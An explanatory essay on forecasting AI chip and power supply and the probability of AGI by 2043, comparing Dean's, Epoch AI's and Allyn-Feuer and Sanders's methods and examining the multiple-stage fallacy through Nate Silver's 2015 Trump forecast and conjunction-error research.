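*AI 2027* is a scenario in which AI companies automate much of their own research by 2027. Its hardware figures come from *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), which estimates that each year chips will deliver 1.35 times as much computing per unit of silicon and chip production will grow 1.65-fold. Dean based the production estimate on packaging and high-bandwidth memory because he expected wafers to remain plentiful until 2027. Together, the two rates increase total computing power about 2.25-fold a year, from 10 million H100-equivalents in March 2025 to 100 million in December 2027.

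Dean looked for the scarcest input in the chip supply chain but implicitly assumed there would be enough power for every chip the industry makes. He multiplied the number of chips by the power each needs, which gave about 60 GW worldwide and 10 GW for the leading company. About 50 GW of the worldwide total would be in the United States, or 3.5 percent of the country's generating capacity.

Dean's chip forecast was close, at 18 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025 against the roughly 20 million that Epoch AI estimates had been sold. His power figures were probably too low. They imply 0.83 kilowatts per H100-equivalent at the end of 2025, whereas OpenAI had 1.9 GW for an estimated 1.7 million, or 1.1 kilowatts each. If OpenAI's ratio were typical and stayed a third higher than Dean's, his corrected power forecast for 2027 would be more than 80 GW.

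Dean also expected growth to slow after 2027, when AI would start to run short of wafers and production growth would fall from 1.65-fold to about 1.25-fold a year. At his rate of improvement in chip efficiency, computing would then grow about 1.7-fold a year. The shortage may have begun early for the newest chips, since AI already takes close to 60 percent of TSMC's 3-nanometre output.

Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* projects world computing capacity to 2031, but it draws heavily on Dean's work, so agreement between the two would add little evidence for either.

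### When the leading companies run out of room

Forecasts that extend past growth must account for the leading developers having grown partly by taking a larger share of the world's chips. In its May 2026 article, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20 percent of working AI computing at the end of 2025. If their share starts at 20 percent and their computing quadruples each year while the world's triples, they will have about 40 percent after two and a half years and over 80 percent after five. From then on they can grow only as fast as total production.

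To keep growing fourfold a year, the industry would have to more than double its spending annually. Epoch AI starts from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Doubling every year from there would bring spending to $8 trillion in 2030, which Epoch AI thinks would be feasible only if AI had already begun to speed up economic growth dramatically.

A slowdown wouldn't stop growth, because new chips would keep adding to the stock. Suppose the stock has been growing 2.6-fold a year, spending then stays flat, and each dollar buys 30 percent more computing every year. Ignoring chips that wear out, the stock would grow 1.8-fold in the first year, 1.6-fold in the second and 1.5-fold in the third.

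Epoch AI's article doesn't forecast when AGI will arrive, but slower growth in training compute could delay it by many years. Suppose developers reach 2e29 operations in 2030 and AGI needs 1e32, the top of Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's range for one training run. A run of that size would be possible in mid-2034 if compute grew fourfold a year, but not until 2043, the year of Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's deadline, if it grew 1.6-fold. If AGI needed only 1e30 operations, the delay would be about two years.

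### Letting investment choose

*GATE* (2025), an economic model from Epoch AI, calculates how much is spent on AI. An imaginary planner divides the economy's output between consumption and investment in AI hardware, AI research and other capital to maximise consumption over time. The hardware includes chips, fabs and data centres. More computing automates more work, which raises output and pays for more investment. The planner pays extra to expand quickly, and energy limits can still hold back growth.

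In a model where a planner buys chips and power together, a shortage of either makes computing more expensive, and the planner decides whether it is still worth buying. In its 2024 study, Epoch AI estimated that by 2030 powering AI chips would cost about 40 percent as much as the chips. At that ratio, if the cost of power doubled, a fixed budget would buy about 22 percent less working capacity. In a forecast based on the smallest limit, halving the available power halves capacity when power is that limit.

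How well this works depends on whether money can buy power in time. A planner can pay for gas turbines, but can't get a transmission line that takes ten years to build in three years at any price. The extra cost of expanding quickly reflects some of this difficulty.

Users choose *GATE*'s assumptions and see the resulting path of investment and growth, so it gives no single forecast to check against events. It can show how much an economy might gain by investing. Epoch AI's 2025 report cites a simplified model in which a large enough training run can automate all work, and the best level of investment quickly reaches double-digit percentages of world output. Actual AI spending is approaching $1 trillion a year, or almost 1 percent of world output. It is lower partly because companies count only what they can earn, while a planner counts benefits to everyone, and partly because companies don't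 know how much computing automation will take. *GATE* has optional settings for both problems, and each tends to reduce investment.

### Three ways of combining

| Forecast | What it measures | How it combines limits | Link between chips and power | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allyn-Feuer and Sanders | Chance of enough wafers and power for AGI by 2043 | Multiplies the odds at each level of need, then averages | Shared need only | 46% |
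| Epoch AI, 2024 | Largest training run by 2030 | Compares four separate limits | Shared run length and developer's share, correlated growth | About 2e29 operations |
| Epoch AI, 2025 | Largest training run in 2030 | Extends each trend | All inputs follow computing growth | About 1e29 operations, 10 GW |
| Dean | World's AI chips in December 2027 | Scarcest stage of chip making, then power from chips | Power always follows chips | 100 million H100-equivalents, about 60 GW |
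| *GATE* | Investment, computing and output over time | One planner pays for all inputs, within energy limits | Same spending drives both | Depends on the settings |

Multiplying probabilities estimates the chance that supply will meet a particular need. Taking the smallest limit in a simulation estimates how much computing will be possible, and the results also give the chance of meeting any given need. Letting investment determine the inputs estimates how much people would build if they expected AI to be worth a certain amount.

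Multiplying the two probabilities and simulating both limits together give similar answers when the target is fixed. Under the 2024 study's ranges, there is a 50 percent chance that power allows a training run of 2e29 FLOP and an 84 percent chance that chips do. Multiplying gives 42 percent. The simulation, which includes the correlation between the two, gives 44 to 48 percent. Correlation could not raise the figure above 50 percent, the chance for power alone. The methods differ much more when the compute needed is uncertain, as it is for AGI.

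Unlike the other two, an investment model lets supply change in response to need. If developers found that AGI needed ten times more computing than they had thought, a simulation of existing construction plans would give the same supply as before. In an investment model, the planner might spend more or decide that AGI wasn't worth the price. A forecaster could use such a model to set the odds in Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's table, which assume that companies already know how to build AGI and want to.

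### A feasible training run and AGI at scale

Epoch AI's 2024 result covers one developer training one model, while Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's covers a whole AGI workforce, which needs far more hardware. Epoch AI estimated that a training run of 2e29 operations would need almost 20 million H100-equivalents for six months. By Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's figures, one AGI worker needs as much computing power as 6 to 600 H100s provide. The chips used for the training run could therefore support 33,000 to 3.3 million workers, at most 1.3 percent of the 250 million in Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's example.

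There is also no agreed reason to think 2e29 operations would be enough to train AGI. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's brain-based estimate is five times higher, and their full range extends far beyond it. In *AI in 2030*, Epoch AI says that extending trends in computing cannot predict when AI will match skilled people at every cognitive task, because nobody knows how much more computing that takes or whether it also needs new algorithms.

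Neither event guarantees the other. A developer could complete the run in 2030 and find that the model still can't do most jobs. Better algorithms could also make AGI possible with a much smaller run, so the world might have enough chips and power for AGI at scale even if no one ever trains a model with 2e29 operations.

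## Does multiplying many steps make AGI look too unlikely?

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders multiply ten probabilities, including the 46 percent for chips and power, and get a 0.4 percent chance of transformative AGI by 2043. The contest's judges had started with estimates between about 10 and 45 percent. Critics argue that multiplying so many steps gives a tiny number for almost any event, including events that go on to happen. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a theorist of AI risk, calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. The objection also applies to the 46 percent itself, which is right only if it assumes a world that already has the algorithms for AGI, a running cost below $25 an hour and cheap, capable robots.

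### Six stages and a 2 percent forecast

The standard example is Nate Silver's August 2015 forecast that Donald Trump had a 2 percent chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. Silver, the statistician who ran the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight, listed six stages that Trump would have to survive, from an early free-for-all to a possible fight at the party convention. Hot Air's *Donald Trump's six stages of doom* (2015) reprinted his explanation that he got 2 percent by assuming a 50 percent chance at each stage. Multiplying the six chances gives 1.6 percent.

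By late March 2016, Trump had passed four of the six stages. Silver's method would have given him a 25 percent chance from there, but prediction markets gave him 75 percent, according to *Multiple stage fallacy*, an article on the explanatory website Arbital. The article allows that Silver may have been right to think beforehand that Trump was unlikely to win. His mistake was probably to assume that a candidate who had won four stages would still have only an even chance at each of the remaining two.

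Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that a candidate is strong and passes each stage with 90 percent probability, and an 80 percent chance that he is weak and passes each with 40 percent probability. His chance of passing the first stage is 50 percent, as in Silver's calculation, but each success makes it more likely that he is strong and will pass the next stage.

| Stage | Chance of passing, given success so far | Chance of having passed every stage so far |
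|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 58% | 29% |
| 3 | 68% | 20% |
| 4 | 77% | 15% |
| 5 | 83% | 13% |
| 6 | 87% | 11% |

The candidate's chance of winning is 11 percent, seven times the 1.6 percent. Once the candidate has passed four stages, the chance of passing the last two is 72 percent, close to the markets' estimate. The candidate's unknown strength links the stages, just as the unknown compute requirement links wafers and power.

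In May 2016, Silver himself blamed his early forecasts mainly on the lack of a statistical model, according to Business Insider's *NATE SILVER*. Morris (2016), in *The One Huuuuuge Thing Donald Trump Taught Nate Silver About Big Data*, reports that Silver had turned "subjective odds" into percentages because he had too little data for a model, as the modern nomination process dates only from 1972. Silver also warned that a single event is weak evidence of whether a probability was right, but he concluded that his early forecasts were overconfident.

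None of the five lessons Business Insider lists is about multiplying stages, so that diagnosis comes from Arbital rather than Silver. Arbital and Silver could both be right, because a model fitted to past candidates would have shown how often those who survived the early stages went on to win.

### How small errors compound

Arbital describes several ways the method goes wrong. Forecasters may estimate a step's probability as it looks today, without assuming that the earlier steps have succeeded. Even those who know to assume this tend to adjust too little, because imagining a surprise changes people's minds less than seeing one. They may also count a step as necessary when there is a way around it. For example, Trump won enough delegates to avoid a convention fight, so he never had to get through the sixth stage.

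People also avoid extreme probabilities. Ten steps at 50 percent each multiply to 0.1 percent, ten at 80 percent to 11 percent, and ten at 90 percent to 35 percent. A forecaster who is reluctant to go above 80 percent on any step will tend to get a low total with ten steps, however likely the event is.

The 2023 forecast's total of 0.4 percent would rise to 2.3 percent if every step were 10 percentage points more likely, up to a maximum of 100 percent, and fall to 0.03 percent if every step were 10 points less likely. Errors that would be hard to notice in any single estimate can therefore change the total by a factor of six or more if they all go in the same direction.

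Multiplying the probabilities is correct if every step is necessary and each probability assumes that the earlier steps succeeded, so Yudkowsky goes too far in concluding that nobody should use this style of reasoning. The dispute is about whether the 2023 forecast meets those two conditions.

### The reply from Allyn-Feuer and Sanders

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders cite Silver's forecast as a warning and concede that multiplying ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds." They check whether their framework makes the mistake of leaving out alternative routes or using unconditional probabilities.

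The paper describes its steps as general enough to allow for alternative routes to AGI, with no particular algorithm assumed. Its one firm commitment, which it defends at length, is that AGI by 2043 would run on semiconductor chips and electricity. Readers who think a step is unnecessary can set its probability to 100 percent. Doing this for robots, for example, raises the combined probability from 0.4 to about 0.7 percent.

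They give the chips and power step as an example of conditioning, saying that their unconditional figure would be "substantially lower" than 46 percent. Conditioning can also lower the total, because success in earlier steps can make later ones less likely. For example, they raised their estimates of the risks of war and regulation because a government that sees a rival close to AGI has more reason to attack or to regulate.

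As a further check, they applied the same framework to 2100 and got 41 percent. With almost eighty years available, they put the chip and power step at 99 percent and dropped the step that requires AGI to learn faster than humans do. The framework therefore does not always give a low answer. This check does not test whether the inputs for 2043 are conditional enough, because with a distant deadline most steps are likely whether or not they are conditioned on the others.

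### What the critics argued

Online critics of the paper most strongly questioned whether the steps are separate requirements. One compared the method to estimating whether the sum of five random quantities will be above average. Each quantity has an even chance of being above its own average, and multiplying those chances gives 1 in 32. But the sum also has an even chance, because a high value for one quantity can make up for a low value for another. Similarly, better algorithms could make up for fewer chips.

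Sanders replied that the paper multiplies conditional probabilities. The critic answered that conditioning doesn't help if failing a step only makes AGI harder to build rather than impossible. At least the war step avoids this objection, because it is the chance that war does not delay AGI past 2043. The paper calculates it from a 40 percent chance of severe war and a 75 percent chance that such a war would cause that much delay.

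The objection is much weaker for chips and power than for most of the other steps, because more of one can only partly replace the other. AGI does require enough of both, provided that "enough" means enough for the computing AGI needs.

Another critic pointed out that the framework has separate steps for events that delay AGI but none for events that speed it up, such as a war that could lead governments to spend far more on AI. This critic guessed that an invasion of Taiwan would have a 20 percent chance of making AGI by 2043 more likely. The critic also thought the paper relied too much on history to estimate the risk of a depression, since a world where AI does a fifth of today's work should be less exposed to one. Removing the depression step raises the total only from 0.40 to 0.42 percent.

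A third objection was that falling AGI running costs and rising chip production are strongly correlated. Sanders agreed and said that an independent forecast of chip production would be much lower than 46 percent. Neither he nor the paper, which uses the phrase "substantially lower", gives a number, so readers can't tell how much the correlation changed the estimate. Sanders thought the main disagreement was about how much AI will speed up its own development. He expected gradual acceleration, because an AI company that automated half its work would still have to wait for chips and experiments. A forecaster who expects much faster acceleration would raise the probabilities of several of the ten steps together.

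### The compute requirement counts twice

The amount of computing AGI needs affects two of the ten steps. It helps determine whether an AGI worker costs less than $25 an hour, which the paper gives a 16 percent chance, and how many wafers and gigawatts the workforce needs. If a worker costs that little, AGI probably needs little computing, so the workforce should also need fewer wafers and gigawatts.

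For the cost step, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders assign a 10 percent chance to each of ten levels of computing per worker. They combine these with the odds that chips become 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 times more cost-effective than the H100. The table below reconstructs the grid that produces their 16 percent estimate.

| Operations a second per worker | Chance before the cost step | Improvement in chips needed | Chance of that improvement | Chance of both | Chance after passing the cost step |
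|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1e16 or less | 10% | 10× | 98% | 9.8% | 63% |
| 1e17 | 10% | 100× | 48% | 4.8% | 31% |
| 1e18 | 10% | 1,000× | 8% | 0.8% | 5% |
| 1e19 | 10% | 10,000× | 2% | 0.2% | 1% |
| 1e20 or more | 60% | over 10,000× | – | 0% | 0% |
| **Total** | 100% | | | **15.6%** | 100% |

Before the cost step, the paper's uncertainty about computing power per worker spans nine orders of magnitude. After it, 94 percent of the probability is on the two lowest levels. The paper partly accounts for this by sizing the workforce using 1e16 to 1e18 operations a second, a range it describes as optimistic. But the next step still gives equal weight to seven levels of need, up to more than a billion wafers, and the top of that range comes from training.

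A world that needed 100 million wafers or more would already have failed the cost step, where the limit of $25 an hour also has to cover a share of training. By the paper's figures, an H100 costs about $2.50 an hour, and the hardware sizing treats the chips of 2038 as faster versions of it. A need for 10 million wafers means 500 million chips, which at that price would cost $11 trillion a year, or $11 for each of the trillion hours of work that the AGI workforce does. A need for 100 million wafers would cost $110 an hour of work, and a need for a billion would cost $1,100.

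The three highest levels should therefore have much less than three-sevenths of the weight, though it need not be zero. If the price of a chip-hour fell to 25 cents, 100 million wafers would cost $11 per hour of work. If AGI also did all of the world's paid work instead of a tenth, even a billion wafers would cost less than $25 per hour of work.

Removing the three levels and keeping equal weights on the other four gives a 79 percent chance of enough chips and power. A forecaster who bases the need on today's AI agents gets the same figure, but here it follows from the paper's own cost step. A stricter version uses the probabilities in the last column of the table and counts only the workforce, not training. The most likely need is then about 3 million wafers. With the paper's 2023 odds, interpolated between levels, the chance of enough chips and power is 52 percent if those wafers need 300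 GW and 70 percent if they need 30 GW. The paper uses both ratios of wafers to power.

All three results are above 46 percent, so the equal weights seem to understate the chance of this step. The correction also makes it less important how the chances of enough wafers and enough power are combined. With only the four lower levels, the chance of enough wafers is about 85 percent and the chance of enough power is 90 percent. Multiplying them gives 76 percent, which is 3 points below the joint estimate, compared with a gap of 17 points with all seven levels.

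### The effect on the total

None of this changes the paper's main conclusion much. The next table replaces the 46 percent with other values and keeps the other nine steps unchanged.

| Chance of enough chips and power | Assumption | Chance of transformative AGI by 2043 |
|---|---|---|
| 29% | Wafers and power independent | 0.25% |
| 46% | The paper | 0.40% |
| 51% | Wafers and power as closely tied as each need level allows | 0.44% |
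| 79% | Three highest need levels removed | 0.69% |
| 100% | Chips and power certain | 0.87% |

Even if chips and power were certain, the paper's total probability of AGI would still be below 1 percent. How chips and power depend on each other therefore matters very little for whether 0.4 percent is roughly right, though it matters a great deal for whether the hardware can exist.

If a reader thinks some steps are almost the same event, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders suggest keeping the least likely one and setting the others to 100 percent. Doing this for the cost and chip steps also gives 0.87 percent. Setting only the cost step to 100 percent has a larger effect, giving 2.5 percent, and setting both to 100 percent gives 5.4 percent.

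A much higher total would require stronger links among all ten steps, or higher probabilities for several of them. If the ten figures were marginal probabilities and the events were as closely linked as possible, the chance of all ten would be 16 percent, the probability of the least likely step, which is within the judges' initial range. So the multiple-stage objection could account for most of the disagreement, but only if it applies to nearly every step, and we can't tell whether it does by correcting chips and power alone.

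### The opposite mistake

People who judge a whole scenario at once tend to make the opposite error and overestimate the chance that several things will all happen. Bar-Hillel (1973), in *On the Subjective Probability of Compound Events*, offered people a choice of two bets. One won if a single marble drawn from a bag with half red marbles was red, a 50 percent chance. The other won only if seven draws in a row, with replacement, were red from a bag with 90 percent red marbles, a 48 percent chance. Most people preferred the second bet. They seemed to focus on the 90 percent and adjust too little for having to succeed seven times.

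Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, found a related error among professionals. In 1982 they asked one group of analysts at a forecasting conference to estimate the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the chance that this would happen and the Soviet Union would also invade Poland. There were 115 analysts in all. The combination can't be more likely than the suspension, because it includes the suspension. But the average estimate was 0.47 percent for the combination and 0.14 percent for the suspension alone. The invasion gave the analysts a reason for the break in relations, which made the longer story more believable.

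A detailed account of how AGI could arrive by 2043 might have the same effect on a reader. Writing out the steps and multiplying their probabilities guards against this, but not against setting each probability too low. Arbital warns that people who know about overconfidence and the conjunction error are especially easy to persuade with a long list of steps, because they distrust high probabilities. The experiments can't show which error is larger for AGI, because their correct answers came from arithmetic or logic, and the probability of AGI can't be checked that way.

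### Does breaking up a question help?

Evidence on splitting estimates into parts is mixed. In *Judgmental Decomposition*, MacGregor and Armstrong (1994) gave ten estimation problems to 280 people. Multiplying separately estimated factors improved accuracy when the quantity was extreme and people were very unsure of it. For more ordinary quantities, it often made the answers worse, probably because each factor adds error.

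The study's problems were about quantities, not the probabilities of events, so the results support the 2023 forecast's estimate of how many wafers AGI needs more than its multiplication of ten probabilities. The number of wafers is extreme and very uncertain, and working it out from hours of labour, operations per second and chips per wafer is the kind of decomposition that helped in the study.

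Businesses do multiply probabilities successfully when they predict sales. An online shop can multiply the share of visitors who open a product page by the share of those who put the product in a basket, and then by the share of those who pay. Each share is measured among people who passed the previous step, so it is already a conditional probability. Silver had few past nominations to learn from, and forecasters of AGI have no past cases, so they have to estimate the conditional probabilities by judgment.

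### Asking for the link directly

A forecaster can check that conditioning for chips and power by estimating the chance of enough power both with and without enough wafers. The paper's table gives 90 percent with enough wafers and implies 23 percent without. The two estimates, weighted by the chances of having and lacking enough wafers, must average to the 57 percent chance of enough power overall.

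In the other direction, the table implies an 80 percent chance of enough wafers, given enough power. Both orders must give the same joint probability, and they do, since 51 percent times 90 percent and 57 percent times 80 percent both come to about 46 percent. Suppose an expert accepted the 51 percent for wafers and the 57 percent for power, but put power given wafers at 75 percent and wafers given power at 85 percent. The joint probability would then be 38 percent in the first order and 48 percent in the second. The expert would have to revise at least one of the figures, and the larger the gap, the less settled their view of how wafers and power depend on each other.

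To help the expert imagine a world with enough wafers, the interviewer can first ask how it might have come about. In an invented example, the expert gives a 70 percent chance that the main reason is that AGI needed few chips, 20 percent that AI revenue paid for a huge expansion, and 10 percent that chip factories did better than expected. If the chances of enough power in those cases are 95, 85 and 57 percent, the weighted average is 89 percent. Without this exercise, an expert might have started from 57 percent and moved up only a little.

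Organisers of forecasting tournaments can also ask about the link between chip and power supply. SciCast, a technology forecasting tournament, ran a conditional forecasting contest in which Sanders came fourth. An organiser could ask whether power suppliers will be able to support 100 GW of AI data centres by 2035 if factories can make 2 million AI wafers a year by then, and ask the same question for the case where factories can't. Only the question whose condition comes true would count towards the score. The questions have to specify amounts, because nobody can settle whether supply was "enough for AGI" before AGI exists. They also have to be about what suppliers could have delivered, judged for example from order books and idle equipment, rather than what companies bought.

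The paper assumes that, once we know how many wafers and how much power AGI needs, having enough wafers doesn't change the chance of having enough power. The difference between a forecaster's estimates of that chance with and without the wafers measures any remaining dependence. If the need is 10 million wafers and 100 GW, a forecaster who raised the paper's 67 percent to 80 percent with the wafers would have to lower it to 54 percent without them to keep the same overall chance of enough power.
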